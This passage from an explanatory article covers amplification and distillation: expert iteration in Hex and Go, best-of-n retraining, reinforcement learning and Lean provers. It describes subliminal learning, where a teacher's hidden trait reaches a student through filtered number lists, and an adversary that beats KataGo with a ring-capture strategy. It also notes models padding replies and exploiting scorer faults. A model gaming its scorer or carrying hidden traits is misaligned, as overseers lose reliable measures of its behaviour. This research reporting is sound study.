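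The number of weights also limits what the student can learn. The student in the loop is as large as each copy in the group, but it has to fit the new behaviour into weights that already support its other abilities, and training on a narrow set of questions can damage those abilities. A developer can reduce the damage by mixing in other kinds of questions or by training a larger student, which costs more per call.

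Distillation can fail even when the extra work is only a choice among a few options. *FASTER* (Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms whose control model generates several possible actions, eight in most experiments. A second network estimates how well each action will turn out, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. When the researchers trained a new control model to produce the selected action directly, it did substantially worse than a system that kept the selection step while the robot was running.

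Dong and colleagues blame the fact that the scorer was still learning, so the action it preferred in a given situation kept changing while the student was learning it. The teachers used by Yu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Reflection stayed fixed during distillation. A developer can do the same in an amplification and distillation loop by finishing each distillation step before updating the group. The result for robots is therefore mainly a warning about updating the teacher and distilling it at the same time.

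Dong and colleagues instead reduced the computation needed for selection. The control model builds each action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. They trained a small network to predict from the noise alone which of the eight candidates would turn out best, so that the large model had to refine only one. With a control model of 3.3 billion weights, this cut the arithmetic per action by a factor of eight and matched the full selection process on most of the tasks. When most of the computation in amplification goes into producing candidates that will be thrown away, a developer may be able to avoid much of it without distilling anything.

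### What else the student learns

The student learns the group's mistakes along with its correct answers. In the earlier example of easy and misleading questions, a large vote raised the score from 54% to 60%, and a student that learned the vote's answers perfectly would make the same gain on similar questions. But it would get the misleading questions right 0% of the time instead of 30%. Ten attempts per question with a perfect checker would therefore score only 60%, down from about 99% before distillation. A developer who has a checker can avoid this by removing the wrong answers from the training data.

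Filtering the data may not stop every unwanted trait from reaching the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, as copies of one model always do.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any output that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each. In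 the wolf experiments, when the student had its usual opening prompt, 8.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf without the training and up to 50.4% did with it.

The teacher in this experiment was an ordinary copy of the model with an extra instruction. An amplification group could easily include such copies, for example if the developer tells one to be a harsh critic and another to take risks. Even if the developer records only their final answers and removes every harsh remark, the student might still learn some of the harshness.

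Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a much smaller set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when the usual opening prompt was missing. When both the training data and the questions came with a prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tried, didn't show the effect.

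These findings make hidden traits less likely to build up steadily over many rounds of full training. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish details of the training method its customers use. LoRA also needs much less memory than full training, so anyone running the loop on limited hardware would have a reason to choose it, and Nief and colleagues did see traits pass from teacher to student with LoRA.

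## Expert iteration: search and imitation in Hex and Go

In 2017, two research groups independently built programs that learned a board game by repeating amplification and distillation many times. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied the method to Hex and named it expert iteration. DeepMind applied nearly the same method to Go in AlphaGo Zero. In both programs, a search through possible moves amplified a neural network, and the network then learned to pick, in a single call, the moves the search had chosen.

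### Monte Carlo tree search

Hex players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the north and south edges, and the other the east and west edges. A game can't end in a draw. Anthony and colleagues used a nine-by-nine board, which is already far too large for a program to try every sequence of moves.

Monte Carlo tree search tries a sample of the possible moves. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, dates the method to 2006 and contrasts it with the older approach to computer chess, in which a program tries every move to avoid missing a hidden threat. Sampling worked much better in Go, but beating world champions took another ten years and the addition of neural networks.

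The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. In each simulation, it walks down the tree from the root. At every position it takes the move with the highest score:

score = r/n + c × √(ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, plays random moves until the game ends, and updates the counts along the path. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

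This plain search knows the rules of Hex and nothing else. It learns nothing from one game to the next.

### The algorithm line by line

Anthony and colleagues call the neural network the apprentice and the search the expert. The apprentice looks at a position once and gives a probability for every move. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Start with an initial apprentice, which may have random weights.
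2. Build an expert by letting the apprentice guide the search.
3. Let the apprentice play against itself and collect positions from the games.
4. Run the expert on each position and record which moves it prefers.
5. Train a new apprentice to imitate those preferences.
6. Build a new expert around the new apprentice and return to step 3.

Steps 2 and 4 are the amplification, and step 5 is the distillation. The positions in step 3 come from the apprentice's own play, as in on-policy distillation.

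The apprentice guides the search through an extra term in each move's score, 100 × p/(n + 1), where p is the probability the apprentice gives the move and n is the number of times the search has visited it. If p is 20%, the term is worth 20 before the first visit and only about 0.2 after a hundred visits. The search therefore starts with the moves the apprentice rates highest but can switch to others as it gathers results.

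Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the expert's single best move and another on the share of search visits that each move received. The two predicted the expert's choice about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, and a network trained on the shares is penalized little for preferring the second, so its training puts more weight on positions where the choice matters.

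How fast the apprentice improves depends on how much better the expert is, which limits the gain in each round, and on how much of that gap training closes.

### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues first trained an apprentice network to imitate plain search. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so a single call to it worked at least as well as 10,000 simulations.

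They then put this network inside the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Calling the network made each search take about twice as long, so plain search could have run twice as many simulations in the same time. But plain search with doubled simulations won only 56% of its games against the original version, so most of the gain came from better guidance rather than extra computing.

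With the full loop running, the apprentice improved at every iteration and learned faster than a network trained by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no search. The researchers later gave the network a second output, an estimate of who would win, and generated about 7.4 million more expert moves. By then, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, meaning that a late network choosing each move in a single call played better than a full search guided by an early network. This is direct evidence that repeating the step brought further gains.

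The final system played against MoHex 1.0, a champion program with hand-written routines for proving that certain moves are bad. It won 75.3% of games when both sides used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Counting simulations rather than time slightly favored the system, because MoHex needed only two-thirds as much time to run the same number. A newer version of MoHex, which the researchers couldn't obtain, was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board. But their system had started without any knowledge of Hex strategy, and its rating was still rising when training stopped.

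### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which ran the loop with about 100,000 times as much computation. For any position, its network outputs p, a set of probabilities for playing at each of the board's 361 points or passing, and v, a prediction of the result between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). Training started from random weights and used no human games.

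The search calls the network once for each new position and uses v in place of a game played out with random moves. On the way down the tree, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average of the predictions found beyond that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and n and N count visits as before. Suppose that c is 1, and that after 100 simulations three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, visit counts of 60, 30 and 10, and averages of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their scores are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.08, so the next simulation tries the second move, even though the network preferred the first.

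During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If the search in this example continues to favour the second move, the final counts might be as follows:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 200 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,300 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0625 |

The new target is each move's share of the 1,600 visits. The program plays a move and continues until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two labels: the visit shares π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training reduces the loss

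loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the winner. The second is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, with the search as teacher. The third discourages large weights (θ stands for all the weights, and this c is a different constant). In the example, the second term is 1.17 before training and would fall to 0.60, its lowest possible value, if the network learned the visit shares exactly. The next search from this position would then begin with 81% on move B and could spend more of its simulations on the positions that follow it.

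The loop can get stuck if the network gives a good move almost no probability, since the search may never try it. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the root of each search. They also played each new network against the current best one for 400 games, and used the new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games and ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero used four.

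The games took only three days because many machines played them in parallel. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds per move would take one machine about twelve years, so roughly 1,500 searches must have been running at once. Such searches don't depend on one another, and in Hex each one produced less than a kilobyte to send back.

### The gap between the network and the search

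DeepMind trained a second, larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it both with search and alone, when it simply played the move with the highest probability:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 in early 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
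| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network with search would be favored by about 200,000 to one in a single game against the network alone. After 40 days of training to imitate a search, the network had learned only part of what the search could do.

Distillation worked better than the figure suggests. The programs in this comparison had five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as the searches in training, so the network was never trained to imitate so strong a player. The search also improved whenever the network did, whereas the Hex apprentice that caught up with its expert was imitating a fixed one. Based on its rating, the network alone would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 graphics processors and its own search.

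Some of the remaining gap probably exists because one call to the network can do only so much computation. A ladder in Go is a chase that can run across the whole board, with each move forcing the next. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training. Later networks did better without search. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) compares its network alone to a top-100 European player in one passage and to top professionals in another.

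The loop works only while the search plays better than the network alone, so progress stops at Christiano's fixed point, where the two agree. But this gap also means that the program has to keep running the search to play at full strength.

### Why the loop worked in games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same recipe to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its program, AlphaZero, learned each game separately with almost the same settings. It dropped the 55% test and always used the latest network. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. Amplification used most of the hardware, with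 5,000 chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the network.

All these games have an exact simulator. The program can list every legal move and compute the position that follows, so it can look twenty moves ahead without getting a position wrong. A robot or a business plan has no such simulator, and small errors in predicting each step add up. A learned simulator can sometimes be used instead. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searched with a model of the game that it had learned, although it still trained on the results of real games.

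The winner is also certain. The scoring rules people use in Go can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero under a version of the rules that a computer can always apply. Because every game ended in a correct result, mistakes in v couldn't reinforce one another indefinitely. A test suite can provide a similar check for a program, but nothing comparable exists for a research plan or an essay.

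Self-play also gives the learner an opponent that improves as it does. A beginner who loses every game to champions can't tell which moves were better, and a champion has nothing left to learn from playing only beginners. A program playing itself always faces an equal, so its games stay informative as it improves. Mathematics problems, by contrast, don't get harder as the solver improves, so someone has to keep finding new ones.

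Finally, the search reliably beats the network that guides it. Positions near the end of a game are easier to judge than the current one, and the search averages over many of them, so it can correct the network's initial errors. Not every form of amplification reliably beats the original model, as the majority vote on misleading questions showed.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play doesn't guarantee that a program can handle every opponent. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned to use its strategy against several superhuman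 programs.

KataGo probably misjudged such positions because it learned from games against itself, in which neither side tried this plan. It would have had few chances to correct the error. More search didn't solve the problem, since the search relied on the same network to judge positions. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still won 65% of games against the retrained program at 4,096 simulations per move. After another round of such training, another new version won 56%, even at 65,536 simulations. An outside opponent had found an error that millions of games between copies had missed, and training on examples of the error wasn't enough to remove it.

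### From games to proofs and text

Formal mathematics meets more of the conditions than most subjects. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer applies each step of a proof exactly and checks that it is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Its network suggests proof steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A tree search tries the suggestions, and the network learns from the attempts.

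Theorem proving has no opponent or standard starting position, so the researchers needed a huge supply of problems. They used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Before this practice, its network had learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and from human-written proofs.

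The main loop used about 80,000 chip-days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. As in Hex, the trained network could do work that had previously required search.

AlphaProof solved over 10 percentage points more of the test problems when its search time rose from two minutes to twelve hours on one chip. Then running the loop on each unsolved problem, by generating many variants of it and training on those, added another 15 points but took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

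Tree search transferred less well to language models that reason in ordinary text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first major reasoning model, lists tree search among the project's unsuccessful attempts. The developers split answers into steps, searched over the steps using a model that scored partial answers, and trained both the language model and the scoring model on the results. Search helped the language model answer questions when the scoring model was already trained, but the developers couldn't get the loop to keep improving the models.

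One reason was that a language model has far more options than a Go player, who has at most 362 choices per turn. The model may choose among more than 100,000 tokens, thousands of times per answer. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, but then the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre answers. The scoring model was also hard to train. In Go, v learns from millions of games that each have a definite result, but it is much harder to tell whether an unfinished argument is on the right track.

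A developer also has to decide what counts as a move in text. *DeepSearch* (2025) treats each block of 256 tokens as one move, which allows about 64 moves in its longest answers. Longer blocks made the search less likely to find a correct solution. Two different moves in Go leave different positions on the board, but two blocks of text can express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that visit counts for pieces of text are therefore a poor guide to what the search has explored.

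The time and money needed for search were another obstacle. In an experiment in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), searching for a solution to one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. AlphaGo Zero needed 0.4 seconds per search and ran hundreds of millions of searches. More search didn't always help, either. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, by Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, found that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on two sets of arithmetic problems as its budget grew, and proposed a different rule for choosing which branches to try.

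One way around these problems is to search only in games, where search works. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained search programs on board games, turned records of their searches into written explanations, and trained a small language model on the text. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although this training covered only board games. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, because the model had no earlier training in following instructions. The improved language model never guided a new search, so this was a single distillation step.

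Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen ran a complete loop in text in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). Their model, QUEEN, combines a small language model with a chess network that already plays at a near-superhuman level. In each round, QUEEN suggests three moves and explains the position each would lead to. Another language model merges the three explanations into one, and QUEEN learns to write the merged explanation directly.

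Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster, despite a drop of 105 points in the fifth round. The loop depended on Stockfish, which supplied a good move when all three suggestions were bad and removed merged explanations that recommended worse moves than before. The loop had no similar check on the chess ideas in the explanations. An AI judge gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of those ideas, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that when QUEEN described a tactic that wasn't on the board, the mistake could remain after the merging step and enter the next round's training data.

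## Best-of-n sampling with retraining in language models

Most loops for language models don't use tree search. A developer collects problems that a checker can grade and has the model write several complete answers to each. The developer then discards the answers that fail, trains the model on the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model. Best-of-n sampling is the amplification step, and training the model on its own successful answers is the distillation step. This method avoids the need to score unfinished arguments, which was one reason DeepSeek's tree search failed.

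### Training on the answers that pass

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, was an early version of this loop. It started with questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and *STaR* kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, *STaR* gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. *STaR* then trained the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. On a test of commonsense questions, the trained model did about as well as one thirty times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

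The loop needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. *STaR* also worked less well on questions with only two possible answers. A guess on these is right half the time, so bad reasoning often passes the check.

Two projects in 2023 used simpler versions without the hints. In what they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight Llama model on correct solutions sampled from several models, raising its score on school math word problems from 35.9% to 49.3%. Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran repeated rounds of sampling and training with the PaLM 2 models, a method they called ReST-EM. Scores on the training problems kept rising, but a second round helped little on new mathematics problems and lowered scores on new programming problems.

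In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) explain that the answers that pass the filter are a fair sample of the model's right answers, so a student that imitates them perfectly keeps the relative probabilities of different right answers and drops the wrong ones. In principle, one perfect round would therefore be enough for any problem the model can sometimes solve. But a problem the model solves 1% of the time takes a hundred draws on average to produce one right answer. With ten draws per problem, it usually supplies no training examples, while a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about nine. Early rounds therefore train the model mostly on easy problems, and harder ones supply few examples until the model improves.

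### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

When the checker gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the developer can train on the best of n outputs. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out exactly which policy this produces. For an output y, let a be the probability that a random output from the original model scores no better than y, and let b be the probability that it scores strictly worse. Then

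new probability of y = old probability × aⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = b/a

The middle factor shrinks the probability of poor outputs very quickly as n grows. The last factor corrects for drawing the same output more than once. It lies between 1 and n, and it is close to n when every individual output is rare, as with long pieces of text. In that case, best-of-4 multiplies an output's probability by about 4a³:

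| Rank of the output among the model's own outputs | Change in probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|
| Better than 10% | × 0.004 |
| Better than 50% | × 0.5 |
| Better than 90% | × 2.9 |
| Better than 99% | × 3.9 |

One step of best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. It removes bad outputs much faster than it promotes good ones, and an output with zero probability stays at zero.

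### Why rounds compound

Suppose the chance of one output scoring q or less is F. The best of n outputs scores q or less only if all n do, which has probability Fⁿ. If a student model learns to reproduce best-of-n sampling perfectly, the best of n outputs from the student scores q or less with probability (Fⁿ)ⁿ = F^(n²). After M rounds, the exponent is n^M. As Sessa and colleagues point out, M rounds of best-of-n with perfect distillation therefore give the same policy as one round of best-of-n^M on the original model.

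With a perfect pass-or-fail checker, only the chance of failure matters. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, use the same formula to show that best-of-n raises the failure probability to the power n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails 99% of the time, so after M rounds of best-of-2 its success rate is 1 − 0.99^(2^M):

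| Rounds of best-of-2 | Success rate with one call | Draws per prompt so far | Draws for the same result without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 10 | 32 |
| 7 | 72.4% | 14 | 128 |
| 10 | 99.997% | 20 | 1,024 |

The success rate nearly doubles in each early round. Ten rounds take 20 draws per prompt instead of 1,024, because each round starts from weights that already contain the earlier gains. If the initial success rate is zero, the formula gives zero after any number of rounds.

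Perfect distillation is a strong assumption, though. In the first round, both draws fail on 98% of the prompts, and two failures give the model no information about what a right answer would look like. The saving is realistic only if the developer has many similar prompts and the model can generalise between them. With 10,000 prompts, the first round would produce about 200 right answers, and training on those would have to raise the success rate on the other 9,800. If training captured only half of each round's gain, ten rounds would bring the success rate to about 41%.

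In practice, a round also takes more than two draws per prompt. The student has to learn how an output ranks among the model's other outputs, and Sessa and colleagues drew sixteen outputs per prompt to estimate this rank in an experiment on summarising text. They still recommend repeating small steps, with n as low as 2. A large n requires more computation for each training example, magnifies errors in the estimated ranks, and eventually leads the model to exploit faults in the scorer.

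Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that repeated rounds of best-of-n sampling and retraining converge. If every round is perfect and the original model gives every possible answer some probability, the model approaches a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers. If the developer mixes some of the original policy back in after each round, the limit stays closer to the original model. They found that the repeated method takes a great deal of computation in practice because every round needs fresh samples, and they proposed an approximation that takes less.

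### How far one round moves the model

To protect a model's other abilities, developers try to limit how far each round changes its policy. They commonly measure the change with the KL divergence from the distillation section. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. The limit is 0.19 for best-of-2, 0.64 for best-of-4 and 5.93 for best-of-1,024. It grows slowly because a thousandfold increase in n adds only about seven to log n.

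*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the model has a huge number of possible outputs, each very unlikely, and n is small in comparison. With a few likely outputs, it can be far too high. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers and one is better, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n becomes. In the example with a 1% success rate, ten perfect rounds give a divergence of 4.60, compared with the bound of 5.93.

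### Reinforcement learning as the continuous form

In the loop described so far, the developer collects a large batch of answers and trains on it before drawing more. Reinforcement learning from checked answers makes the rounds so short that the process is almost continuous. The model answers a small batch of problems, the checker grades the answers, training adjusts the weights slightly, and the updated model answers the next batch.

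Dai and Du show that rejection sampling and reinforcement learning have the same goal when the checker gives a pass or fail. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, then as the penalty shrinks, its ideal policy approaches the original policy with the wrong answers removed. The methods differ when the student is imperfect, because rejection sampling minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which makes reinforcement learning more likely to lose some of the right answers.

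The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, whereas rejection sampling trains only on the right ones. In R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without human-written examples of reasoning, this raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved in a single attempt from 15.6% to more than 70%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) credits R1 with a surge of interest in this kind of training, which has since driven progress in mathematics among open models. Leading companies mostly keep their training methods secret.

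Like the simpler loop, GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers are wrong, because they all get the same reward and the weights don't change. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. Developers therefore choose problems of suitable difficulty. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a project that trained a model to write proofs in Lean, used only problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts.

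Continuous training isn't always worth the extra compute. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tested this on a mental-health chatbot, using a trained model that scored each reply by predicting how the user would behave afterwards. One version of the chatbot learned from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies collected in advance, and another was trained continuously with GRPO on the same scores. In simulated conversations, the first version matched the GRPO version on the predicted chance that users would return. GRPO took about seventeen times as many GPU-hours, and its replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content. The result may not carry over to mathematics, where a correct checker leaves less room for this kind of padding. Another version, trained only to imitate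 the high-scoring replies, did worse than best-of-n selection without any training.

A developer may also plan to keep using best-of-n after training, as the next round of the loop does. The model then needs only one good answer in each group. Chow and colleagues trained a small Google model for this purpose, giving more weight to right answers on problems it usually failed. The share of MATH problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, and the accuracy of the answer chosen by a trained scorer rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

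### Retraining compared with more sampling

Computer-checked proof is the strongest domain for this loop. Lean checks the whole proof, whatever its style or length, so a lucky guess can't pass as it could if only the final number were checked. Computer-checked proof also provides the clearest comparison between retraining a model and giving it more attempts.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to an OpenAI model with 774 million weights. The researchers took about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In each round, the model searched once for a proof of each theorem. The researchers then added the successful proofs to the training data and retrained from the same starting model on everything collected so far.

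After eight rounds, the share of mathlib theorems outside the training set that the model could prove with one search had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. On the training theorems, the share rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof became shorter. The training data already included human proofs of all the training theorems, so the model's own proofs were useful in addition to the human ones. By the end, more than 90% of the training data came from the model.

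Polu and colleagues compared this loop with one that kept searching for proofs but never retrained. They also estimated how the second loop would have done if the compute used for retraining had gone to extra searches. They made this estimate by shifting a fitted curve, not by running a separate experiment. The number of theorems proved rose considerably faster with retraining.

A second experiment used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The researchers supplied proofs for only a hundred easy examples. The loop with retraining eventually proved 6 of the 800 hardest inequalities, while repeated sampling without retraining proved none. The difference is small, and the comparison did not adjust for the compute used in retraining. But the result shows how the loop can make progress on problems the model almost never solves at first. Training on proofs of easier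 inequalities let the model prove slightly harder ones, and those proofs then became training data.

They then added 327 textbook and competition exercises they had translated into Lean by hand, and tested the model on miniF2F, a separate set of competition problems. The table gives the percentages of problems it solved in the test half.

| Searches per problem | Before the loop | After the loop |
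|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 8 | 31.1 | 34.5 |
| 64 | 33.6 | 36.6 |

The retrained model did better with 8 searches than the original did with 64. On mathlib theorems, however, it did slightly worse, proving 71.6% with 8 searches while the original proved 73.7% with 64.

The full loop used about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, a type of Nvidia chip, and one search took about six minutes. The same computing could have run 480,000 searches. If retraining saves 56 searches on each competition problem, it will have saved as much computing as the loop used after roughly 8,600 problems. Someone with only a few hundred problems might do better to search for longer, but a company that will run the model millions of times has a strong reason to retrain it.

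Other improvements can help about as much as retraining. *Thor* (2022) gave a language model access to an older kind of automatic theorem prover and reported gains similar to those from expert iteration, with far less computation. Retraining can also be combined with other improvements. *Lean-STaR* (2024) trained a model to write an informal thought before each proof step. With expert iteration, the model solved 45.4% of the miniF2F problems when it used these thoughts and 43.0% when it did not.

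### Finding problems at the right difficulty

The loop in Lean needs statements to prove but no proofs of them. Writing the statements by hand is still slow, and the model of Polu and colleagues proved only 100 of their 327 exercises. The rest were too hard for the model, so they supplied no training data.

Later projects had language models produce the statements. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used machine translations of ordinary mathematics to start the loop, and AlphaProof did the same with its 80 million statements. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Goedel-Prover, which *Bourbaki* (2025) describes, trained a series of models on a large collection of translated statements. Each model learned from the proofs that earlier models had found and then tried to prove the remaining statements.

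Another approach gives the prover something like the improving opponent that AlphaGo Zero had. In STP, a 2025 system also described in *Bourbaki*, one model invents statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover learns from those it proves. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse such pairs by treating theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the prover meets their other assumptions, choosing new statements by a kind of random walk makes the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. In experiments, however, the inventing model tends to drift towards complicated but unimportant statements, and Chen and Li propose rewarding variety to counter this. Their growth result concerns only the number of theorems proved, so it gives little evidence about whether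 the additional theorems would interest a mathematician.

A model can also learn from its failures if it repairs them. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) revises a rejected proof until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out, then trains on the successful repairs. Its mistakes change as it improves, so repairs from an earlier version become less useful. Repeating the loop supplies repairs for the current version's mistakes.

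Some projects train on data they haven't fully checked. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Cohen and Giunchiglia, 2026) started with proofs that Lean had verified, ordered from easy to hard. It then created variants of the statements and had the model write proofs for them, without requiring Lean to accept each one. This produces more training data from a small collection, but it may teach the model some invalid proofs.

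### Provers and general models in 2026

Specialised provers were very strong by the end of 2025. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to use Lean during training, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Two other systems, including Numina-Lean-Agent, which coordinates general-purpose models, solved all 12.

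By late 2026, general models could match or beat many specialised provers without further training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. When Lean rejects a finished attempt, another model call summarises what the model has learned, and the work continues from that summary. The weights never change, so this is amplification without distillation. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 past Putnam problems in PutnamBench, with a single long attempt at each.

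With a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, solved 50 of a hundred research-level conjectures with known solutions, the same number as AlphaProof. With a limit of $4.89, it solved 64. It also solved 43 of a hundred advanced algebra problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model specialised in Lean.

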